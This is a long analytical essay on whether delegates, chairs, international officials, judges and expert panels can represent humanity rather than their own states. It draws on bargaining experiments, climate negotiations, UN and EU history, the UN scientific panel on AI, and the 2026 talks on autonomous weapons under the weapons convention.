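The direction of the results is more credible than their size. In both the German and the Korean experiments, people were tougher when their own side was watching. İriş and colleagues also cite earlier work by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, in which players became more aggressive when their own group watched.

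Diplomats might behave differently from students because they negotiate for a living. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) compared 132 college students with 102 Americans who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy, policy or business strategy. The experienced group included former members of Congress and former State Department and Treasury officials. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a prize and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The prize was $100, which the players would receive only if they won a lottery.

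A purely selfish player would accept a dollar. The students' minimum demand averaged $25, and the experienced group's averaged $31. The experienced group also offered more, an average of $43 compared with the students' $39. Within the experienced group, people with more experience tended to demand more. Age probably doesn't explain this, even though older people tend to have more experience, because demands did not rise clearly with age in a separate sample of 1,007 online workers.

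In Grieco's formula (own gain minus *k* times the other side's lead), someone who will accept no less than $31 of $100 is behind by $38, so *k* is about 0.8. For a student who will accept no less than $25, *k* is 0.5. In the earlier example, the treaty gave A 4 and B 2, while racing gave each of them 1. A delegate for B with the experienced group's *k* would value the treaty at 0.4, less than racing, and refuse it. A delegate with the students' *k* would value it at 1, the same as racing, and be indifferent.

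The calculation is rough because it treats an average as one person. The participants were also bargaining for their own money rather than for a country. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experience makes negotiators coolly calculating. It also suggests that the ten-state bargain could fail if the two countries that build frontier AI tried to keep nearly all the gain, because the other eight delegates might reject a small gain if they found the split insulting.

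Negotiators who insist on a decent share for their own side do little to help people outside the talks, because they may be content with a deal that leaves a third country with nothing.

### Fairness that suits your own country

Negotiators who care about fairness still have to agree on what is fair. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2007), in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, studied four principles for sharing out the work of cutting emissions:

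- every person in the world gets the same emissions allowance;
- every country cuts by the same percentage;
- countries pay in proportion to their emissions;
- countries pay in proportion to their national income.

Lange and colleagues estimated what each principle would cost the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the developing countries including China. Separately, they had e-mailed a questionnaire in 2004 to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, asking which principle each party favoured. Of these, 230 took part.

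The answers mostly matched the estimated costs. Equal allowances per person would have been extremely expensive for the United States, and 53 percent of respondents thought its most important principle was equal percentage cuts. Equal allowances would have suited the developing countries best, and respondents named that principle most often for them (38 percent). For the EU, 55 percent named payment in proportion to emissions, which was its cheapest option if poor countries got no exemption. But respondents also thought the developing countries supported payment by emissions and by income, although both were estimated to be expensive for them.

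The survey measured what people thought the parties favoured, so it is indirect evidence about the negotiators themselves and better evidence about how people judge motives. Among EU respondents, 52 percent said material self-interest played an important part in the EU's choice of principle, compared with 71 percent of respondents from developing countries. Asked about the developing countries' choice, 75 percent of respondents from those countries and 97 percent of EU respondents said self-interest played a part. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), a later paper using the same kind of data, reports that people also credited better motives to regions that supported the principle they preferred themselves.

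Delegates negotiating over AI would have the same choice of principles. If states agreed to limit computing power, a leading country could call equal percentage cuts fair, while a populous country that was behind could ask for equal computing power per person. Both countries' delegates might sincerely believe they were speaking for humanity, but each would probably suspect the other of representing a domestic industry.

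### What do the represented want?

A delegate who follows the public's wishes would have good reason to consider foreigners if the public wants that. The best evidence that it does comes from climate change. Eco-Business' *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’* describes a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89 percent wanted their government to do more about global warming and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to help.

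Officials seem to think the public is much less willing to pay than it says it is. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, asked 191 people at the 2024 assembly to guess how many would give the 1 percent. Their average guess was 37 percent, but most people say they are willing.

Oxford's Smith School reports that the 191 attendees, who included at least 24 active negotiators as well as politicians and staff of the UN and other international bodies, were wrong by about as much as the general public. With so few confirmed negotiators, the finding is more reliable for the people around the talks than for the negotiators themselves.

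The gap may also be smaller than it looks. People can easily tell an interviewer that they would give up 1 percent of their income, and some of those who guessed 37 percent may have been estimating how many would actually pay. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States that compared what people support with what they do. One of the researchers said the gap was not due to "ignorance or bias".

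Even a delegate who knows that 69 percent of people are willing to pay might give more weight to the 31 percent who are not, just as the Korean delegates listened mainly to the less willing teammate.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and about three quarters thought international laws should regulate AI. This shows support for the negotiations, but it is weaker evidence of whether people want their own delegate to give anything up for foreigners. Someone can favour international rules mainly because they hope the rules will restrain other countries.

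A better question would include a cost. Accepting the power-grid clause, which mainly protects people abroad, would cost the delegate's country a net $20 million a year. In a country of 50 million people, that is 40 cents per person a year. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and would give 1 percent of it to fight climate change is offering $400, although part of that would go toward protecting themselves. If people would actually give even a small fraction of what they told the climate interviewers they would, many would probably accept the 40 cents, and a delegate told to block the clause could tell the government so. The government could check with an opinion poll, which would cost far less than $20 million.

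## Can people appointed by states serve the whole?

In the experiments on delegation, a leader whom the whole group could vote out did much better for the group than representatives who answered only to their own teammates. Humanity can't vote anyone out, but for about a century states have been creating posts whose holders are supposed to serve everyone, even though a government nominated them.

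Some of these posts barely separate people from their home governments. The chair of a conference, for example, usually stays on a foreign ministry's payroll throughout. At the other extreme, people who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from any government. Their independence still depends partly on who chose them, who decides whether they get another term, and where they will work afterwards.

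### Conference chairs

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006) that states rely on a chair to keep the agenda manageable, broker compromises, and speak for the conference to outsiders, because they can't do these jobs well without one. Brokering matters most here, because delegates have reason to hide what they would accept. They may tell the chair privately what they would not tell each other, and the chair can then write a text that all of them would accept.

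In the ten-state example, the rule would cost the two builders 60 and be worth 80 to the other eight, but their written bids produced no deal. A chair who has heard the true figures can propose that the eight pay the builders 70, which leaves each side 10 ahead. But a payment of 62 or 78 would also leave both sides better off, and only the chair knows that. Tallberg's theory implies that a chair from a builder state would propose a payment close to 78, which would still help both sides but give the builders most of the gain.

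Even this may be too hopeful, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to mediated negotiations. If delegates expect the chair to split the difference, they have as much reason to exaggerate to the chair in private as in the plenary. A chair can do better only if delegates are more candid than the theorem assumes or the chair can check what they say.

How much a chair can favour their own country depends partly on how decisions are made and how the chair is appointed. A chair has less room to do so under consensus than under majority voting, because the text has to satisfy everyone. Where the chair rotates, Tallberg expects governments to tolerate some favouritism, since each gets a turn and no turn lasts long. Where states elect a chair, they can choose someone from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, or appoint two co-chairs who will watch each other. The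 UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance did both, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which is home to a frontier developer. States can also appoint an international official, who may favour the organisation's ideals but is less likely to favour one country.

Tallberg's evidence comes mostly from the European Union, where governments take turns holding the presidency for six months. *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg's book, finds that governments used the office both to make negotiations more efficient and to influence who gained. In one case Tallberg studied, France chaired the treaty talks in 2000 and ended them with as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. France would have fought for this without the presidency, so the result is only weak evidence of the office's influence. Rotating the presidency also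 evens out favouritism somewhat, which a one-off conference on AI can't do.

Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs try to be impartial because everyone expects it, and lose influence if they aren't. The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 gives this some support. Early on, somebody leaked a draft by the Danish hosts, and many developing countries concluded that the chair was working for the rich ones. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, had consulted so widely that she could declare a consensus over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. The other delegations applauded. Overruling Russia or the United States would be harder, and the chair of the November 2026 weapons conference did not do it.

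### Neutral men and neutral actions

International civil servants work for their organisation, not for a state. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and requires governments not to try to influence them.

The idea of an international staff was fairly new. In the first plans for the League of Nations, nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, would have taken turns serving its council. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead hired an international staff, who became for the time being "the servants only of the League of Nations". When governments were setting up the UN, one proposed that the UN should need a state's consent to hire its citizens. Most of the others rejected this because it would have given governments power over the staff.

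In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, angry about the UN's operation in the Congo, wanted to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and non-aligned countries. All three would have to agree before the UN could act. He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men".

Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swede who was then Secretary-General, replied in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961) that officials may have sympathies and ideals as long as they don't let these influence their actions, and that judges have the same obligation. Two weeks later he told a press conference that Khrushchev might be right that no one is neutral, but that a person with integrity could still act neutrally.

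That was hard to do in the Congo. The Security Council had told Hammarskjöld to give military help to the central government, which then split into rival groups, each with foreign backers and each claiming to be the government. The Council's members were too divided to say which group they meant, and doing nothing would have meant abandoning an operation the Council had ordered. He describes narrowing his choices by relying on the Charter and earlier resolutions, talking privately with ambassadors, and consulting an advisory committee of governments with opposing views, but he admits that he still had to use some personal judgement.

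Hammarskjöld seems right that actions matter more than feelings, and other people can check actions. His final test is weaker. He says officials have done their duty if they know themselves to be free of personal influences, but people are often the last to notice their own bias. (He was also defending himself, since the Soviet Union was accusing him of exactly that.)

Hammarskjöld's argument about careers is stronger. Some UN officials are on secondment, meaning a government lends them for a year or two and then takes them back. The commission that prepared the UN's first rules had already concluded that such people could not be expected "fully to subordinate the special interests of their countries" while their future depended on those countries. Hammarskjöld thought the UN could manage with some short-term officials but would be under serious strain if they made up more than about a third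 of the total. The Soviet Union generally let its citizens work at the UN only on secondment.

Western governments put pressure on the staff as well. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities investigated the loyalty of US citizens working for the UN. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American staff for refusing to answer a Senate committee's questions and let the FBI work inside the UN's headquarters. His successor, Hammarskjöld, made the FBI leave. Hammarskjöld's account, in which the organisation stood up for its independence, is generous to Lie.

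The Secretary-General's job is less secure than that of permanent staff. The UN's founders rejected a three-year term because it might be too short for real independence, and the normal term is now five years. But the Security Council has to recommend every candidate, so any permanent member can block one. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although all fourteen other members supported him. A Secretary-General who wants a second term has reason to keep all five permanent members content.

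### Do people change sides in Brussels?

The European Union has some officials who must serve the whole union and others who represent their own countries. Each member state has one national on the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces them. The EU's treaty requires commissioners to be completely independent and to take no instructions from any government. In the Council, ministers vote on the proposed laws for their own countries, and national officials prepare the decisions under instructions from their governments.

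Commissioners still depend on their national governments, which each suggest a candidate before the European Parliament votes on the whole Commission. After five years, commissioners who want another term need their government to nominate them again. Lord Cockfield, whom Margaret Thatcher sent to Brussels, drew up the programme for the single European market and pushed it harder than she liked, and in 1988 she declined to renominate him.

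Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, looked for favouritism in the EU's farm spending, the largest part of its budget at the time. When the commissioner for agriculture came from a given country, that country's share of the whole EU budget was about 1 percentage point higher, or roughly €850 million a year. This is good evidence that the duty of independence doesn't remove national bias, at least when commissioners have money to hand out. It doesn't show whether governments asked for the money or commissioners understood their own country's farmers best.

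National officials can come to consider the group as well as their own governments. Jeffrey Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, studied the ambassadors who represent their governments in the EU Council's main preparatory committee. They meet every week, often for years. Lewis found that they had come to habitually explain their objections, help colleagues in difficulty at home, and look for consensus even when they could have outvoted someone. They also argued with their own capitals for instructions that would allow a deal. German officials joked that their *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative) was really a *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor).

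But in Lewis's account, the ambassadors kept their national loyalty and added a second loyalty to the group. Much of his evidence comes from interviews, and diplomats may like to think of themselves as more reasonable than the governments they answer to. The second loyalty was also to the other member states, not to people outside the Union.

Liesbet Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005) used surveys of senior European Commission officials from 1996 and 2002 to examine whether working there changed their views. Support for European integration was high, but length of service explained little of it. Officials' earlier experience in their own countries explained more. If this is true elsewhere, states that want impartial officials should select for impartiality rather than expect the job to instill it.

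Lewis and Hooghe can both be right, because years of meetings can teach people how to deal with each other without changing what they believe. Delegates on AI mostly have less time to learn even how to deal with each other, since many of them meet for a week or two a year.

### Judges and their home states

Judges must be impartial. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms, and judges can stand for re-election. No government can dismiss them. A state that has a case before the Court but no judge of its own nationality may appoint an extra judge for that case, called a judge ad hoc.

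Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* that judges voted for their home state about 90 percent of the time. Judges with no connection to either side would vote for a given side about half the time on average. Judges also favoured states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo studied cases from 2005 to 2016 in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* and found strong evidence that judges favour the states they come from or that appointed them.

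One reply is that judges who vote for their own states do little harm. If each side has a judge and both vote for their own side, their votes cancel out and the remaining judges decide. Another reply is that such a vote doesn't prove the judge was pressured or even consciously biased. A government will naturally appoint a lawyer who already sees the law as it does, although this won't reassure the other side much.

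Judges on the International Court of Justice sometimes vote against their own countries. In 1952 the British judge Arnold McNair agreed with the majority that the Court could not hear Britain's case against Iran for nationalising its oil industry. In 2004 the American judge Thomas Buergenthal agreed that the United States had violated the rights of Mexicans on death row.

Bias that doesn't cancel out is a more serious problem. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) found that judges divide along much the same lines as their home countries do in the General Assembly. In March 2022, for instance, the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, with only the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. If most of the judges came from one camp, a state in the other would have reason to worry that the Court was biased against it.

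However, Dyevre's method uses only votes on which the judges disagreed, so it can't show how often they agree. All fifteen judges, including the American and the Chinese, supported the 2025 climate opinion. Judges from rival countries can evidently agree on a question that matters to everyone, though agreement may have been easier because the opinion wasn't binding.

The need for re-election is the easiest part of the problem to fix. Judges of the International Criminal Court and the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term, so they don't need a government's support to keep their seats, though they may still want another job from that government later.

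### The choice of 1946

Soon after the Second World War, the UN had to decide who should sit on its new Commission on Human Rights, whose first big task would be to write an international bill of rights. A preparatory group chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt met in New York in the spring of 1946. Roosevelt recalls in *The Promise of Human Rights* that the group's members were chosen as individuals, but that one or two nations insisted on naming their own.

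Roosevelt told the group that the peoples of the world saw them as their representatives, whatever government they came from. She also said that they should sometimes argue for what they believed was right even if their own government would find it difficult, according to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Commission on Human Rights of the Social and Economic Council Summary Record* (1946). (She reminded them, too, that they had a duty to represent what their governments believed.)

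The group then discussed whether the permanent members should be independent. K. C. Neogy of India thought they should, since the body appointing them, the Economic and Social Council, already consisted of governments. René Cassin of France agreed, but said that commissions of individuals had often reached "lofty conclusions which were never observed", while commissions of government representatives had been less ambitious but more effective. He proposed that governments nominate candidates and the Council choose among them.

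The Soviet member, Nikolai Kriukov, agreed with Cassin. On 13 May another Soviet official, Alexander Borisov, arrived and announced that Kriukov had only been an observer. The group's *Report of the Commission on Human Rights to the Second Session* (1946) recommends independent members and records Borisov's dissent.

The Council took up the report on 31 May. The Soviet delegate said that government representatives would be better at finding practical solutions. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Fifth Meeting* (1946) records Philip Noel-Baker of the United Kingdom replying that members must feel free to raise questions that might embarrass governments, and could hardly do so as government representatives. The United States supported independent members. That afternoon Norway took the Soviet side, arguing in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Sixième séance* (1946) that government representatives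 could more easily get decisions accepted at home. Yugoslavia's delegate also sided with the Soviets, although his country's member of the preparatory group had agreed with Cassin.

The Council rejected independent membership for the UN Commission on Human Rights. It gave eighteen states a seat each and let their governments choose the representatives. The Council had to confirm each person, but this was usually a formality. Because the seats belonged to governments, disputes between governments also came into the Commission. In 1950 the Soviet representative asked the Commission to exclude the Chinese representative, who came from the defeated Nationalist government. The chair ruled the request out of order, partly because the Council had confirmed him.

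Both sides in the 1946 debate turned out to be partly right. The commission drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Roosevelt and Cassin both worked on it as representatives of their governments, and the approval of so many states has helped it last. But in 1947 the commission also decided it had no power to act on the complaints people were sending from all over the world, and it kept to this for about twenty years. Independent members would probably have wanted to act, though governments might have ignored them, as Cassin feared.

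### Forty experts on AI

The UN made the opposite choice for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and the Assembly's rules allow no more than two from any one country or employer. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The members come from universities, companies, campaign groups, governments and international organisations.

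The Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

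The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The General Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against only him.

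Ukraine's objection points to a weakness in the rule that members serve in a personal capacity. Members promise not to take instructions, but most of them keep their jobs. Someone who works for a state bank doesn't need instructions to know what the state would dislike, and someone who works for an AI company doesn't need them to know what the company would dislike. Having 40 members helps, because one biased member can't do much. It would also help if the panel published its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, as the British delegate suggested.

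The panel finished its first report in about three months and presented it in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Ressa says the report finds that AI could do a great deal of good, that its dangers are real, and that the consequences of delay are getting worse. Bengio says in the same article that scientists can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

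Few governments would let a delegate say that so bluntly during a negotiation. But the panel reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies, and governments do not have to act on its findings.

### Approving climate science line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, tries to get both independent science and official support. Scientists write its long reports. Each report also has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments can therefore soften or delete a finding, but they have little chance of inserting a false one.

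Some arguments are over a single word. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the report's most important finding, that humans were already changing the climate. The scientists had called the human influence "appreciable". After a long argument this became "discernible", but the finding stayed in.

Parts about what countries should do have fared worse. The economist Robert Stavins helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he writes that governments would approve his part of the summary only if it left out everything that made any of them uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75 percent of the text. Stavins noted that many of the delegates were also negotiators in the climate talks, and had good reason to keep out sentences that someone might later quote against them. The full chapter,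 which far fewer people read, kept its content.

In return, governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved, though they still can. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report.

Line-by-line government approval would work badly for reports on AI. The IPCC takes years to produce each of its main reports, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. The most contested findings would also be about companies from two countries, and either country could block a sentence. The UN's AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, so the United States has no veto over what the panel writes, even though it could vote against the panel's existence.

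### Independence and power

States rarely give much power to people they can't instruct. They can't instruct the AI panel's members, and the panel can criticise anyone but can't make binding decisions. By contrast, ministers in the EU's Council, who take instructions from their governments, make laws for some 450 million people.

Some officials appointed by states can make binding decisions. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in 2018, and the World Court's judgments bind the states in a case. Governments agreed to both arrangements before they knew which decisions they would lose. EU members also get a great deal in return, including access to one another's markets. The World Court offers states less, and in 1985 the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after the judges decided to hear Nicaragua's case against it. A state with a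 large lead in AI would probably be just as reluctant to let independent officials rule on its best models.

Independence from governments also doesn't make anyone answerable to humanity. A panel member who ignores their own government answers mainly to colleagues and their conscience. The votes of 117 states give the panel wider authorisation than any delegate has, but people outside those governments can't appoint or dismiss its members. Its best claim to represent humanity is that it may act for humanity's good, and whether it does depends heavily on who its members are.

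Independent experts can still make it easier for delegates to agree by reducing doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. Suppose a panel that most governments trusted had published the estimate that the power-grid clause would prevent $570 million of damage abroad each year. A delegate could still block the clause, but could no longer say nobody knew whether it would help. The countries protected by the clause would also know how much they could pay for it and still come out ahead.

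The ozone treaty combines the two kinds of body well. Its technical experts serve in a personal capacity and assess which chemicals industry can replace, and at what cost. Governments use these findings when they tighten the treaty's binding limits. The AI panel can do the experts' part, but the Global Dialogue that receives its reports can't make binding rules.

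## What happened in the talks on autonomous weapons?

Unlike the Global Dialogue, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lets governments make binding law. The 1980 convention has five protocols, each of which works like a small treaty on one subject, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Its members can add another protocol if none of them objects. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and the talks have continued since, longer than any other negotiations between governments over a use of AI.

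An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone that flies over a wood and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous in this sense, while one whose pilot decides when to fire is not. Some systems are harder to classify, such as one that proposes fifty targets to an officer who has two minutes to approve them.

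### The expert group's draft

The expert group first met in 2017, and in 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including one that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and kept revising it.

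Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The women's peace organisation WILPF (2026) reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

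The group held its last session in September. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, describes about 15 hours of editing in which American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards. These required the weapons to be predictable and reliable, told users to consider ethics, and required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The two teams, each with about ten lawyers, were nearly twice the size of other delegations, and the smaller ones could not keep up. The group adopted what remained by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

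More lawyers would have helped the small delegations only up to a point. Under the consensus rule, a delegate who wanted to keep the clause on verifying targets would have had to threaten to block the whole report. Every state has the same veto, but a government that wants new rules would defeat its own purpose by using it, while one that is content without them would lose little.

### Five days in November

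On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Italy, France and Germany, called on the convention's next major conference to agree a strict mandate to negotiate. An Irish-led plan set aside 25 days in 2027 for the work, with a draft protocol due that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

The conference nearly failed to start. Russia was angry that the EU, an observer at these meetings since 1995, kept using its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted to confine observers to the end of the day and to stop them if any state complained that they were being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Two smaller CCW meetings the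 week before ended without adopting their agendas.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia, one of the convention's 128 states parties, blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates got round the veto by meeting informally, but Russia still kept the observers out (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

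By the middle of the week, campaigners had counted 98 states on the other side. Stop Killer Robots describes them all as supporting a treaty in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while the legal news site Jurist describes them as supporting a treaty or open to negotiating one.

A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, followed the wording as it changed. Press reports match his account of how the talks ended.

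| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with all of these words in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
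| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped in the last hours of the talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had used it on Monday when he urged delegates towards a treaty, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 in the morning. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

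A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. The new mandate also goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the experts will now work on an instrument and not just on elements for one. But it doesn't commit any state to a binding result, and Russia or the United States can refuse one in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

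### What each side said

The United States wants voluntary norms and would leave each state to control its own weapons in line with the laws of war. It has argued since at least 2018 that automation could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, and that a ban could prevent this. In 2023 it launched a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Voluntary norms also suit its plans, since the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

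This objection to binding law is less convincing because American diplomats also helped to remove the clause on verifying targets from the September draft, which was not binding.

Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The first point has some merit, since an army that fires on civilians breaks the law whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. The majority answered that the people who wrote those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. For example, the laws require a commander to distinguish civilians from fighters, but don't specify how much the commander has to know about what a machine will do after launch. If Russia is right, it should have had little to fear from Friday's "framework protocol", which would mostly have written down existing law.

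Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. They argued largely that it was urgent. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and governments find it harder to give up a weapon once their forces depend on it.

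Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the compromise. His government called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni told reporters that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In the same report, a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

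The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it "regrets" that states failed to agree to a clear and immediate mandate. It wants law that keeps "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people, as well as systems whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Neither he nor the Red Cross is asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

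### Humanity, or states without the weapons?

Ninety-eight states make up 77 percent of the convention's members, which would be enough under any ordinary voting rule. It is harder to say whether they represent most people, because the answer depends heavily on how one counts a few very large countries. Press reports say the United States, Russia, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. Together these seven countries have about a tenth of the world's population. But India, which voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, has more people than all seven combined.

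Opinion polls help the majority's case. In surveys that Ipsos carried out in more than 25 countries, about three in five people opposed the use of these weapons, and majorities did so in the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots paid for the surveys, and few respondents can have thought much about the subject. Still, on the mandate view of representation, the Irish delegate's position may have been closer to what Americans said they wanted than the American delegate's was.

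A sceptic would say that the 98 countries were acting out of self-interest. Most of them have no significant autonomous weapons and little prospect of leading in the technology, so they would lose nothing from a ban and might be protected from countries that have them. But their self-interest doesn't make them wrong, just as it doesn't make island states wrong to push for deep cuts in emissions.

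It does mean that the majority had little reason to weigh the arguments for the weapons. A delegate for humanity would have to consider the soldiers who might live because a machine went in their place, and the small country that can't match its neighbour's army in numbers. They would also have to consider the warlord who could attack a town with a thousand cheap drones without having to persuade any troops. Limits like Türk's, which would leave some autonomous weapons legal, seem easier to defend on these grounds than a complete ban.

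The best test would be whether countries with something to give up also supported binding rules. France, Germany and Italy all have large arms industries, and all three joined the October call for a strict mandate. In Geneva, though, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Their support seems to have weakened as they came closer to having to give something up. But both may only have been looking for wording that Washington would accept, and by the final hours Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had also softened their positions.

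Some of the people most exposed to these weapons had hardly anyone to speak for them in the talks. In Sudan, for instance, the government that officially represents civilians is fighting a civil war. Campaigners and the Red Cross might have spoken for these people as observers, but Russia had kept observers out.

### Would a different delegate have changed the result?

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates muttered that Russia was playing a two-level game, using its limits at home as leverage. The claim about instructions may have been true, but the Irish-led plan had been public for a month, and Moscow could have sent new instructions in minutes. If it sent none, it had decided not to agree to negotiations.

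If the Russian delegate had disobeyed and said nothing when "negotiate" was on the screen at two in the morning, the Americans would have had to accept the word or object alone. They might have accepted it, since that text no longer promised a treaty. But the delegate would have risked a career, or worse, and Russia could still have blocked the finished instrument in 2028 because the text kept the words "by consensus".

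As chair, Thöni could in theory have declared a consensus over Russia's objection, as the Mexican chair did over Bolivia's in Cancún, but that would have gone against the convention's customs. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus under the convention has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

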